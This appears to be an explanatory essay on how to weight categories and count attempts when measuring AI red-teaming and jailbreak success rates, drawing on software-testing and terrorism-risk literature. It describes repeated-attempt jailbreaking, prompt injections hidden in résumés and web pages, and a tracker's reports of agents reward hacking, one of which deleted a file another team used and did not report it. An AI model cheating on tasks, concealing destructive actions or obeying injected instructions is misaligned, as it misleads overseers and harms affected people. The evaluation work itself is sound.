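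In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely four Claude models were to produce a particular harmful statement. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

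They also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, sampling whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

These forecasts depend on test prompts and later prompts coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model, a case they didn't study. Their largest forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular assistant would require a much longer extrapolation. And if the test contains no prompts of the kind that causes the worst failures, the ten highest scores can't reveal those failures.

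Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts with their own estimates. They used 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst risks among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were reliable. But they split the questions at random, so versions of the same question probably ended up in both groups. Predicting failures on an unfamiliar topic would be a harder test.

### Whether prior beliefs come back in

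Every one of these methods uses a guess about where failures lie, but the frequentist concedes little by using one for estimation. In the worked example, the tester chose where to draw the first 10,000 conversations based on a belief about failures. The estimate of 0.9 per 100,000, however, came from the observed failures and the category's measured share of traffic. Someone who expected no failures there would have to accept the same figure. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise, sometimes disastrously, but the formula doesn't use the guess as a probability.

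Certification is different because the test results in the example are consistent with an overall rate as high as 31 per 100,000. A tester who reports a rate of about 1 per 100,000 must also believe that the rest of the traffic is nearly free of failures, and 10,000 clean conversations are little evidence for that. If the failure rate in the rest is either 10 per 100,000 or 1 per million, the clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.37. Someone who began at even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of 27 percent. To get down to 5 percent, they would have to start at about 12 percent, so most of their confidence would come from what they believed before the test.

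A frequentist could try to replace this belief with the frequency at which testers correctly named the dangerous categories for earlier models. But even if they had succeeded for 20 models out of 20, the exact form of the rule of three would still allow a 14 percent chance of missing something next time. Those successes also count as evidence only if the new model belongs to the same series as the old ones, which is the reference class problem again.

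Assumptions about the structure of the problem can also take the place of a prior. Jones and colleagues assume that the straight line continues. Arief and colleagues can guarantee an upper limit if making a dangerous situation worse in every respect never makes it safe. That assumption is often reasonable for cars, but it is hard even to say what "worse in every respect" would mean for prompts.

None of this supports the principle of indifference, because the useful beliefs are informed ones, such as the belief that a model is more likely to do serious harm when someone asks about weapons than when someone asks for a recipe. A tester who treated all requests alike would have no reason to search the 0.1 percent of traffic where most of the failures are.

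A tester who regards weights as a choice can report the two parts of the result separately, giving an estimate of 0.9 percent for the suspected category and an upper limit of 0.03 percent for everything else. Whoever decides on the release would then see that the second figure is a limit on what the test could have missed, and could order more tests outside the suspected category if that limit is too high.

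## Whether there is a distribution to learn when an adversary chooses

Estimates of rare failures assume that users don't go looking for requests that make the model fail. But attackers try different requests until one works, and then they can send it again.

In the earlier examples, the tester could estimate the usage distribution from logs and the failure rates from tests, because neither depended on the other. Attackers make usage depend on the failure rates. When a developer repairs a weakness, attackers have a reason to switch to another, and the logs from before the repair record attacks on a model with different weaknesses.

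Symmetry is no better a guide to the weights. A tester may see no difference between two categories of request, but an attacker who has tried both knows which one works. The order of requests also matters, because one successful attack makes more of the same kind likely, so the requests are not exchangeable.

### Scoring by the worst category

A tester who can't determine the weights can still work out which weights would suit the attacker best. For any weights that add up to 1,

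Σ w f ≤ largest f

The two sides are equal when all the weight falls on the category with the highest failure rate. In the running example, an attacker who can choose freely succeeds 20 percent of the time against model 1 and 10 percent against model 2, whatever the usage shares are. Caution about the score does not support equal weights, even though caution about variance supported drawing equal numbers of prompts.

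The worst-category score reflects only attackers' requests. Suppose a share *a* of all requests comes from attackers who always choose weapons, and the rest are split among the categories in the usual proportions. Model 2 has the lower overall failure rate only if *a* is above about 2.8 percent. The threshold would be lower if weapons failures counted for more than everyday ones.

The score also depends on how the tester divides the cases. Suppose model 1's 20 percent on weapons is an average over five kinds of weapon, with a rate of 60 percent for one kind and 10 percent for each of the others. Splitting the category raises the worst-category score from 20 to 60 percent. A split can never lower the score, because some part must be at least as bad as the average. If the tester keeps splitting, the score becomes the failure rate on the worst prompt, which may be close to 100 percent for every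 model. To get a useful number, the tester has to limit how long the attacker can search.

Chance also inflates the score. If a model fails on 10 percent of cases in each of 20 categories and the tester runs 50 prompts per category, the highest measured rate will be about 18.5 percent on average. Testing the apparent worst category again with new prompts removes this bias.

### Counting repeated attempts

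An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At 10 percent per try, the chance of success within ten tries is 65 percent, and at 20 percent per try, it is 89 percent. With enough tries, the difference between the two models on weapons almost disappears. A developer who blocks accounts after several suspicious requests limits the number of tries, *k*, which can protect users as much as lowering the chance of success per try, *p*.

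The formula can give a badly wrong result if the tester puts an average into it. The table compares two invented models that attackers test with ten harmful goals. Attacks on Model A always succeed for two of the goals and never for the other eight. Attacks on Model B succeed 20 percent of the time for every goal.

| How the tester counts success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each goal | 20% | 20% |
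| At least one success in ten attempts | 20% | 89% |
| Success in all ten attempts | 20% | Almost 0% |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the last rule to find attacks that work reliably. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate falls under that rule but rises under the second.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow the chance of success to differ between goals. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a share *Sₙ* of the goals has given way after *n* attempts each, the share after a larger number *N* is then approximately

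1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n/N)^α

When many goals have only a tiny chance of success, α is small and the success rate climbs slowly. For example, if attacks have achieved 60 percent of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, they will have achieved about 84 percent after 1,000.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three attack methods, two older models and two automatic graders. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate into the retry formula, was off by 12 points, partly because it treats a request that has failed 100 times as one that will never succeed.

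The number of attempts also changed which attack looked most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for the other. Feng and colleagues warn that α is specific to a particular set of requests and may change if the mix does, so their method predicts the effect of repeated attempts but not what attackers will request.

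### When attackers respond to the defense

Analysts of terrorism risk have argued over whether anyone can predict what attackers will choose. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that an attacker may react to the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who expects strong defenses against the top two and thinks the bottom two are too hard will choose the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what will work, may copy whatever the experts consider most promising, in which case even a random ranking would prove correct.

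Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B 60 percent. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defense, 100,000 if the defender concentrates on that attack, and 200,000 if the defender splits the budget. On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

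But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40 percent chance that it would not, and the attacker then turns to A. Concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The probability of attack A is 0, 30 or 40 percent, depending on what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox advise defenders to list the probabilities that fit what they know and choose the defense whose worst expected loss over that list is smallest. This is less extreme than worst-category scoring because it considers only probabilities the defender can't rule out.

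A developer can make the same mistake with logs. Suppose 90 percent of attackers on model 1 ask about weapons and 10 percent ask about hacking, where the failure rate is 5 percent. The developer then cuts the weapons failure rate from 20 to 1 percent. Weighting by the old shares gives a predicted success rate of 1.4 percent for a single attack, but the rate is 5 percent if all the attackers switch to hacking.

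### Attackers as a population

Whether attackers would switch depends on what they want. Someone trying to build a weapon gains nothing from malware, but someone who wants to embarrass the developer may accept either. An analyst can study attackers' aims, skills and budgets like those of any other population.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), to whom Brown and Cox were replying, defended attack probabilities on similar grounds in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They would estimate the probabilities given current defenses and attackers' present aims and abilities, then estimate them again when defenses change. They suggest showing decision makers the old estimates beside the new ones, because a defender often can't tell whether attackers have noticed a new defense or changed their plans because of it.

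They also argue that experts who refuse to give numbers are still making estimates. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of the analysts had meant a 65 percent chance, but the State Department had understood something much lower. When he asked his coauthors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. An evaluator who says only that attackers "might" target a category can be misunderstood in the same way.

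Researchers have begun to measure attacks on AI systems in real use. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* reports hidden instructions to AI screening models in about 1 percent of about 200,000 real résumés. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how common such instructions are on web pages and what their writers want. Google and the security company Forcepoint found instructions ranging from pranks to attempts to manipulate search results, steal data or delete files, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

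These studies support the claim that attackers' aims form a distribution that can be partly measured. They are weaker evidence about the future, because each describes attacks under the defenses of its time and counts only the attacks that the researchers recognized. Job applicants may also behave very differently from people seeking weapons. *OllamaDrama* (2026), which used decoy AI servers to record real attacks, found attackers adapting their methods to the AI systems, so recording attacks does not justify assuming that they will stay the same.

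### A probabilistic threat model

In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose a probabilistic version with three parts:

1. Success criteria, which determine whether a response to a given request counts as unwanted behavior.
2. A distribution over harmful goals, from which the test draws its requests.
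3. Conditions of attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

A tester who has specified all three, and how to combine repeated attempts, can treat a measured attack success rate as an estimate of a definite probability. The name is slightly misleading because most published rates are the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed.

The threat model allows a compromise between usage weights and the worst case. Attackers with a fixed goal will use whatever request achieves it, but different attackers have different goals. If *D* is a goal's share of all attacks, the score is

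Σ D × (chance that at least one permitted attempt achieves the goal)

Suppose 70 percent of attackers want help with hacking and 30 percent want help with weapons. At the running example's rates, attackers who try once succeed 9.5 percent of the time against model 1 and 4.4 percent against model 2. With ten independent attempts each, 55 percent succeed against model 1 and 32 percent against model 2. Attackers with either goal succeed less often against model 2, so it is safer under any mix of the two goals. The number of attempts matters more here than the mix, which is useful to know if the mix is hard to measure.

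This definition lets a tester take *D* from logs of real attacks or choose it to represent particular concerns, as long as the tester states which when publishing the result.

### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89 percent and an older one 31 percent. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but had generated only one response per request with the older method. If each response had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would include at least one harmful response 98 percent of the time.

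They then tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, some of which made the responses more varied. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20 percent under most settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose as the responses became more varied. More variation reduced the chance of success on many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. This hardly affects the average for one attempt but makes a large difference over 49, as with models A and B.

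Repeating requests unaltered also worked surprisingly well compared with specialized attacks. In an earlier comparison of 17 methods against Llama 2 7B Chat, the best achieved 88 percent of the goals, counting a goal as achieved if any of about 50 attempts worked. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each unaltered request 50 times and reached 83 percent. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on how much the specialized methods added.

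Grading errors can also create false differences. If α is now the true success rate, the measured rate will be on average

(share of real successes detected) × α + (false alarm rate) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. The grader could still report a success rate of 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second, if it misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. Retries increase the chance of at least one false alarm per goal. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent and independent errors, a model that never misbehaves would appear to fail on 63 percent of goals after 100 attempts at each.

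The worst category in a test may also be an artifact of its prompts. In the comparison of 17 methods, requests about political activities had the highest success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and found that answering only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Scoring those models by their worst category would have meant scoring them on these ten requests.

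Even with good prompts, one category may contain easier requests than another, so a higher attack success rate doesn't prove that the model is more vulnerable in that category. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the comparison reasonable if both sets of requests follow the distribution of harmful requests in actual use. The difference then describes how the model behaves in use, which is the frequentist's answer applied to attacks.

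Kaur adds that a high attack success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure would cut the odds by only a third. Kaur also warns against counting each step of a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last response, has run one trial.

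### How benchmarks compare with real requests

A tester choosing a distribution of goals would like to know whether existing attack benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are much more similar to one another, in both wording and meaning, than to ordinary user queries.

The benchmarks therefore concentrate on a narrow range of requests. But by measures that compare whole collections instead of pairs of prompts, the two benchmarks were at least as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from ordinary use (0.014 to 0.020). A model's result on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its result on the other.

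The benchmarks were designed to imitate real attacks, and none of this shows that they fail to. Checking how well they succeed would require a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

### Weights from attackers' best responses

Game theory offers a way to derive weights without such a collection. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) explains that in a security game, the defender first commits to a plan, usually a randomized one, and the attacker observes it and chooses the best response. The US Transportation Security Administration has tested a system based on such games for possible use at more than 400 airports.

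Suppose model 1's developer divides a fixed safety budget between hacking and weapons, and spending a share of it on one category removes the same share of failures there. The attacker is content with any success. If the developer spends half on each, the failure rates fall to 2.5 percent for hacking and 10 percent for weapons, so the attacker chooses weapons. The best plan puts 20 percent of the budget into hacking and 80 percent into weapons, because the rates are then equal:

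0.8 × 5% = 0.2 × 20% = 4%

The attacker now has no reason to prefer either category. The game's solution also gives the attacker a mix, chosen so that the developer can't gain by moving money from one category to the other. That requires

(hacking share) × 5% = (weapons share) × 20%

so 80 percent of attacks are on hacking and 20 percent on weapons. A tester could use these shares as weights. They are neither equal nor based on past frequencies, and they don't put everything on the worst category, because the defense is already concentrated there.

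The answer depends on what the tester assumes about attackers. If a weapons success is worth twice as much to the attacker and does the developer twice as much harm, the weapons share of the budget rises to 89 percent and the weapons share of attacks falls to 11 percent. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) solves larger games of this kind, using as inputs the attacker's reward for each target and the effect of defending it. In one randomly generated example, the best plan reduced the defender's expected loss by about 80 percent compared with defending every target equally. That example shows how much worse an equal division can be when the inputs are correct, but for attacks on AI models the tester would have to estimate them.

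Attackers may also fail to choose the best response. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, take a subjective view of probability and argue that a player should act on beliefs about what an opponent will do, without assuming that the opponent follows game theory's solution. Harsanyi objects in his reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that this ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He also argues that the theory can help in forming reasonable expectations even when players aren't fully rational. A tester can follow both views by starting from the game's mix and changing it if records of real attacks show that attackers keep choosing something else.

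## How each view designs a red-team exercise

A red team has to choose prompts based on its view of weighting. Suppose it can run 1,000 prompts on model 1 from the running example. That model's failure rates range from 0.1 percent for everyday requests to 20 percent for requests about weapons.

### Four ways to spend 1,000 prompts

A frequentist would draw 1,000 requests at random from the usage logs and count each once. A tester who relies on the principle of indifference would run 250 prompts in each of the four categories and take the plain average. Someone who regards weights as a choice could run the same prompts but report each category's failure rate, plus a total weighted by usage share. A tester preparing for attackers could try 40 prompts in each category, use the other 840 on whichever category fails most often, and report the attacks that worked without giving a rate.

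| Design | Everyday / medical / cybersecurity / weapons | Expected failures | Of these, on weapons | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample by usage | About 900 / 80 / 19 / 1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.29% in use |
| Equal numbers, plain average | 250 / 250 / 250 / 250 | 65 | 50 | 6.5% on this mix |
| Equal numbers, usage-weighted total | 250 / 250 / 250 / 250 | 65 | 50 | 0.29% in use, plus four category rates |
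| Adaptive search | 40 / 40 / 40 / 880 | 178 | 176 | A list of successful attacks |

The usage sample has an 82 percent chance of containing no weapons failures. A sample with equal numbers of cases from each category contains about 23 times as many failures, so its plain average failure rate is also about 23 times the rate in use.

Weighting the results by usage corrects the total and keeps all 65 failures for the developer to study. But a single everyday failure then adds 0.36 percentage points to the total, which is more than the true rate, and this makes close comparisons less reliable. Model 1 fails less often in use than model 2, and a test of 1,000 logged requests on each model would show this about 80 percent of the time. Equal numbers with usage weights would show it only about two thirds of the time. The plain average would almost always make model 2 look better.

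This design reports no success rate because the figure depends on how the tester divides prompts among categories. In the adaptive search, 17.8 percent of the prompts succeed. If the tester had tried 100 prompts per category before concentrating on weapons, 14.6 percent would have succeeded against the same model.

### Dividing the inputs or drawing at random

Software engineers compared designs like these through much of the 1980s and 1990s. Most testers preferred partition testing, which divides a program's inputs into categories and runs at least one test from each. Random testing ignores the categories and draws from all the inputs. Duran and Ntafos simulated both methods in 1984 and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective.

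Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe the simulation and extend it. The program has 25 or 50 categories. Each has a 2 percent chance of failing on at least 98 percent of its inputs, and otherwise fails on fewer than 5 percent. The partition tester runs one test per category, and the random tester runs the same number of tests in all. If θ is the overall failure rate and θᵢ the rate in category *i*, the chance of finding at least one failure is

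random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

partition testing: 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θₙ)

The two chances were close. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partition tests, so dividing the inputs was worthwhile only if it raised the cost per test by less than 28 percent.

Hamlet and Taylor found this so surprising that they varied the numbers, but random testing remained at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing. An extreme case helps explain why. Suppose a program has *k* input categories of equal size, where *k* is large, and fails on every input in one of them. Partition testing, with one test per category, is certain to find the failure. The probability that *k* random tests all miss it is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, or about 37 percent, so random testing finds it about 63 percent of the time.

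Partition testing did better compared with random testing when the categories with high failure rates were ones that random tests seldom reached. In one series of simulations, partition testing had a 68 percent chance of finding a failure and random testing had a 58 percent chance when failure rates were unrelated to how common a category was. The chances were 71 and 48 percent when failures were strongly associated with uncommon categories. Another simulation had 24 categories that random tests would almost never reach. When the overall failure rate was low, partition testing was clearly better if each of the 24 had at least a 1 percent chance that all its inputs would fail. Random testing was better if that chance was 0.1 percent.

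Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only because it puts more tests where failures are likely. Making the inputs within each category more alike hardly mattered. They proposed "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to code that was written by the least experienced programmer, has a history of failure, was changed late or makes its author uneasy. Partition testing has an advantage for Model 1, since the model fails most on the rarest category. A red team could similarly find categories where failures are likely by looking at where earlier versions failed and what the developer has recently retrained.

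*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, said that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect.

### When equal numbers are safe

In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used algebra instead of simulation to show that dividing the inputs into categories can help, make no difference or do harm. If every category contains the same number of inputs and gets the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure.

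Real categories are rarely equal in size. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews the more general result that allocating tests in proportion to each category's size is never worse than testing at random, wherever the failures lie. No other allocation has this guarantee.

A random test passes with probability 1 − θ, the arithmetic mean of the categories' pass rates weighted by size. With proportional allocation, the chance that all *n* tests pass is the geometric mean of those pass rates, with the same weights, raised to the power *n*. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so proportional allocation is at least as likely as random sampling to include a failure.

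The proof also works if size means share of use, but the guaranteed gain may be small. For model 1, 1,000 prompts split in exact proportion to use have a 94.5 percent chance of finding a failure, compared with 94.2 percent for random ones. An equal split is almost certain to find one, but it can do worse than both if the failures are elsewhere. If a model failed on 0.3 percent of everyday requests and on nothing else, an equal split would find a failure 53 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the other two methods.

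Chen and colleagues select inputs uniformly because a tester with no information about failures has no reason to prefer some inputs to others. Unlike the earlier argument for equal weights, which concerned what users ask, this one concerns where the program fails. It can support testing the same number of prompts in each category. Suppose each of the running example's categories has an independent 5 percent chance of being completely broken. Four prompts, one per category, will reveal a broken category 18.5 percent of the time. Four requests from the logs will do so only 6.7 percent of the time, because most of them will be everyday requests.

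The best use of indifference in red teaming may be to justify sampling categories equally, but it doesn't justify weighting them equally in the score. It also depends on how the tester divides the categories. If a tester splits weapons into five categories and still gives each an independent 5 percent chance of being broken, the chance that at least one weapons category is broken rises from 5 to 23 percent.

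### Finding failures and improving the model

The chance of finding a failure is a questionable measure of a testing method if some failures matter more than others. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) instead compared methods by how often the program would fail after developers fixed everything the tests revealed. They contrasted operational testing, which draws inputs as users would, with debug testing, which looks for failures.

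Their model groups inputs that the same repair would fix. Let *q* be the chance that a user's input falls in such a group, and *d* the chance that a single test does. After *T* tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure rate is

Σ q(1 − d)ᵀ

In operational testing, *d* equals *q*. The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that each repair works completely and causes no new failures. Developers who retrain a language model can't count on that, since training it to refuse one request may change how it handles others.

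With a single group of failures, debug testing is better if it increases *d* by a larger factor than it increases the cost of a test. A weapons prompt is about 70 times as likely as a random logged request to make model 1 fail. If the only goal were to find any failure, a weapons prompt would be worth up to about 70 times the cost of a random request.

With several groups, debug testing can find more failures and still leave a worse program. In one example, a program has one large weakness that affects 1 percent of uses and five small ones that affect 0.1 percent each. The developers have six tests. To meet the target of a total failure rate of at most 1 percent, they must repair either the large weakness or all five small ones.

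| Method | Chance of finding any weakness | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 9% | 6% |
| Debug testing, each small weakness found 50% of the time | 97% | 4% |
| Debug testing, each small weakness found 70% of the time | Over 99% | 18% |
| Debug testing, each small weakness always found | 100% | 100% |

The debug tester has one test for each weakness and only a 1 percent chance of finding the large one. Even a tester who finds each small weakness half the time meets the target slightly less often than chance.

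Which method is better can also depend on the number of tests. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one fairly common weakness, which debug testing is good at finding, and 19 rarer ones that it almost always misses. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.23 percent with debug testing and 0.25 percent with operational testing. The rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the expected rate is 0.19 percent with debug testing and 0.07 percent with operational testing.

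The same thing can happen with model 1. Of the 65 failures that the equal test finds, 50 are about weapons. If the developer used those 50 to eliminate weapons failures, the failure rate in use would fall by only 7 percent. Eliminating everyday failures would cut it by 32 percent. Frankl and colleagues use the term "debugger's nightmare" for a long run of apparently successful repairs that do no real good.

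That judgment rests on their assumption that a failure's importance depends only on how often it occurs. They acknowledge this assumption and suggest analyzing each level of severity separately. If a weapons failure counts 1,000 times as much as any other, repairing weapons removes 99 percent of model 1's total harm, and the red team was right to spend its time there.

Programs also differ in which weaknesses they have. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) extended the analysis to a population of programs that developers might have produced. Testers rely on experience with similar programs, so a method that works well on average may fail badly on the program they are testing. In the paper's example, one method leaves an average failure rate of 1 percent and another leaves 1.5 percent. But the first method leaves 4 percent of programs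 with failure rates above 2.5 percent, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent for the second, so a cautious buyer might prefer the second.

Pizza and Strigini found stronger arguments for operational testing than earlier studies had. Their simplified model can't show which method is better for language models, but the concern about variation applies to red teams too. A team whose prompts target the last model's weaknesses may miss a new weakness, so finding no failures would be weak evidence about the new model.

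Hamlet and Taylor point out that after developers repair a fault, there is no reason to attach further significance to the debug tests that revealed it. A model trained on a red team's successful prompts will probably pass them next time, so the team needs new prompts to measure the improvement.

### Equal numbers per harm category

Designers of safety benchmarks often give each category the same number of test cases. SORRY-Bench (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. The published version has 44 categories with ten basic prompts each, and the main score is the share of prompts with which the model complies. Because the categories are the same size, this share equals the average of their compliance rates.

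Xie and colleagues wanted to correct an imbalance in earlier collections, where some kinds of request appeared far more often than others. Those proportions came from how people had assembled the collections, so there was no reason to think they represented real use. Equal numbers are reasonable for a test of whether a model's refusals cover a whole policy. Each category determines 1/44 of the score, so someone who disagrees with the 44 categories also has a reason to disagree with the score. Ten prompts per category are also too few to estimate each category's rate reliably. At a true rate of 20 percent, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

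AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, used 12,000 confidential prompts for official tests. It grades a system overall and in each category by comparing its share of unacceptable responses with that of a reference system.

Comparing a system with a reference makes a grade easier to interpret when nobody knows the failure rate in actual use, but the overall grade still depends on the weights. Suppose AILuminate graded model 1 with model 2 as the reference. Model 1's failure rate would be 1.9 times the reference's with equal category weights, earning a "Fair", but just under half the reference's with usage weights, earning a "Very Good". The category grades don't depend on these weights, so a buyer with an unusual mix of users should rely on those.

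Neither benchmark needs the principle of indifference, because its designers can defend equal numbers as a decision to cover every hazard on the list.

### Searching for variety

Automated red teaming can produce thousands of successful attacks that are all much the same. *Rainbow Teaming*, by Samvelyan and colleagues (2024), addresses this with a grid. In its main safety experiments, the rows are ten categories of risk and the columns are ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. The program takes a prompt from one cell, rewrites it to fit another cell and tests it on the target model. If a judge rates the new prompt as more effective than the one already in that cell, the new prompt replaces it.

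Each cell holds one prompt for one combination of risk and style, so every combination has the same weight no matter how many prompts the program tried there. The designers want broad coverage, partly because varied attacks are more useful for training a safer model. Equal weights suit that purpose because a hundredth version of the same role play would add little.

However, the share of cells with a successful attack measures coverage, and like any success rate over repeated attempts, it rises with the length of the search. Two models' grids are therefore comparable only if the program searched both equally hard.

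Software testers have a similar method called adaptive random testing, which spreads test inputs as far apart as possible. Inputs that cause failures are often close together, so after a test passes, a distant input is more likely than a nearby one to reveal a failure. Chen, Kuo and Liu report that the method detects failures better than ordinary random testing and runs more of the program's code with the same number of tests. To use it on prompts, a tester must first decide how to measure the distance between them, and the grid of risks and styles is one way to do that.

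### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

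Each scenario determines 4 percent of the score, so an environment with more scenarios has more influence on it. The repeated runs measure how consistently an agent behaves in a scenario, but they add no scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8 percent across the 25 scenarios, so it cannot have cheated in more than 20 percent (25 × 0.8) of the runs of any one scenario. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 62.8 percent, so it must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios. Almost any sensible weights would rank Astra ahead of Gemini. Different weights could more easily reverse a small gap, such as the one between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 1.1 percent. That gap amounts to less than a tenth of the runs in one scenario.

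The tasks are ordinary, with little at stake. The rationale is that cheating on them is a warning about behavior when the stakes are higher. Cawley (2026) quotes this rationale as a headline in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. On this rationale, the scenarios serve more as evidence of a general tendency to cheat than as a sample of use. Equal weights then make sense if each scenario provides about as much evidence of that tendency as the others. Gray Swan could check this by testing whether some scenarios predict misbehavior elsewhere better than others.

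Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. Astra's figures are 1.4 percent for chemical misuse and 2.9 percent for biological misuse. Because Gray Swan publishes them separately, it doesn't have to decide how the two kinds of harm compare. Neither figure measures a determined attacker's chance of success, since attackers can try again.

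Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming competitions, called Arena, which supply attacks for its benchmarks. In one set of Arena figures, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 2.8 percent of the messages broke a model's safeguards, but 26 percent of the people did so at least once. Weighting every message equally gives the most weight to the people who sent the most. The rate per message is suitable for comparing models under similar attack. A developer deciding whether to ban an account after repeated attempts needs something closer to the rate per person.

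### Matching the design to the purpose

A red team can follow different designs at different stages. It could use 500 of its 1,000 prompts to search for weaknesses, let the developer fix them, and then run 500 fresh requests from the logs. If all 500 passed, the failure rate in use would be at most 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The sample would probably contain no weapons requests, so a claim about weapons would need its own test. If 250 fresh, independent weapons prompts produced no failures, the failure rate for prompts of that kind would be at most 1.2 percent, with the same confidence.

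| Purpose | Prompts to run | Weights | What the tester may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find failures to repair | An adaptive search where failures seem likely, with some prompts spread across other categories | None | These attacks worked within this budget |
| Compare versions | The same prompts for every version, none of them used in training or repair | Any set that the tester can defend and fixed beforehand, with category results alongside | This version did better on this mix of cases |
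| Forecast the rate in use | A random sample of recent requests, or samples from each category | Usage shares | Users of this kind should expect about this rate while usage stays similar |
| Bound a severe harm | Many independent prompts about that harm, including the strongest known attacks | None from other categories | With no failures in *n* prompts, the rate for such prompts is at most about 3/*n* |

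The limit in the last row is valid only if the prompts were drawn at random from a defined pool about that harm. Attacks that the team improved step by step belong in a separate count.

Whoever reads a red-team report can judge its score only if the report states:

- where the pool of prompts came from and which users or requests it leaves out
- how the tester chose prompts from the pool
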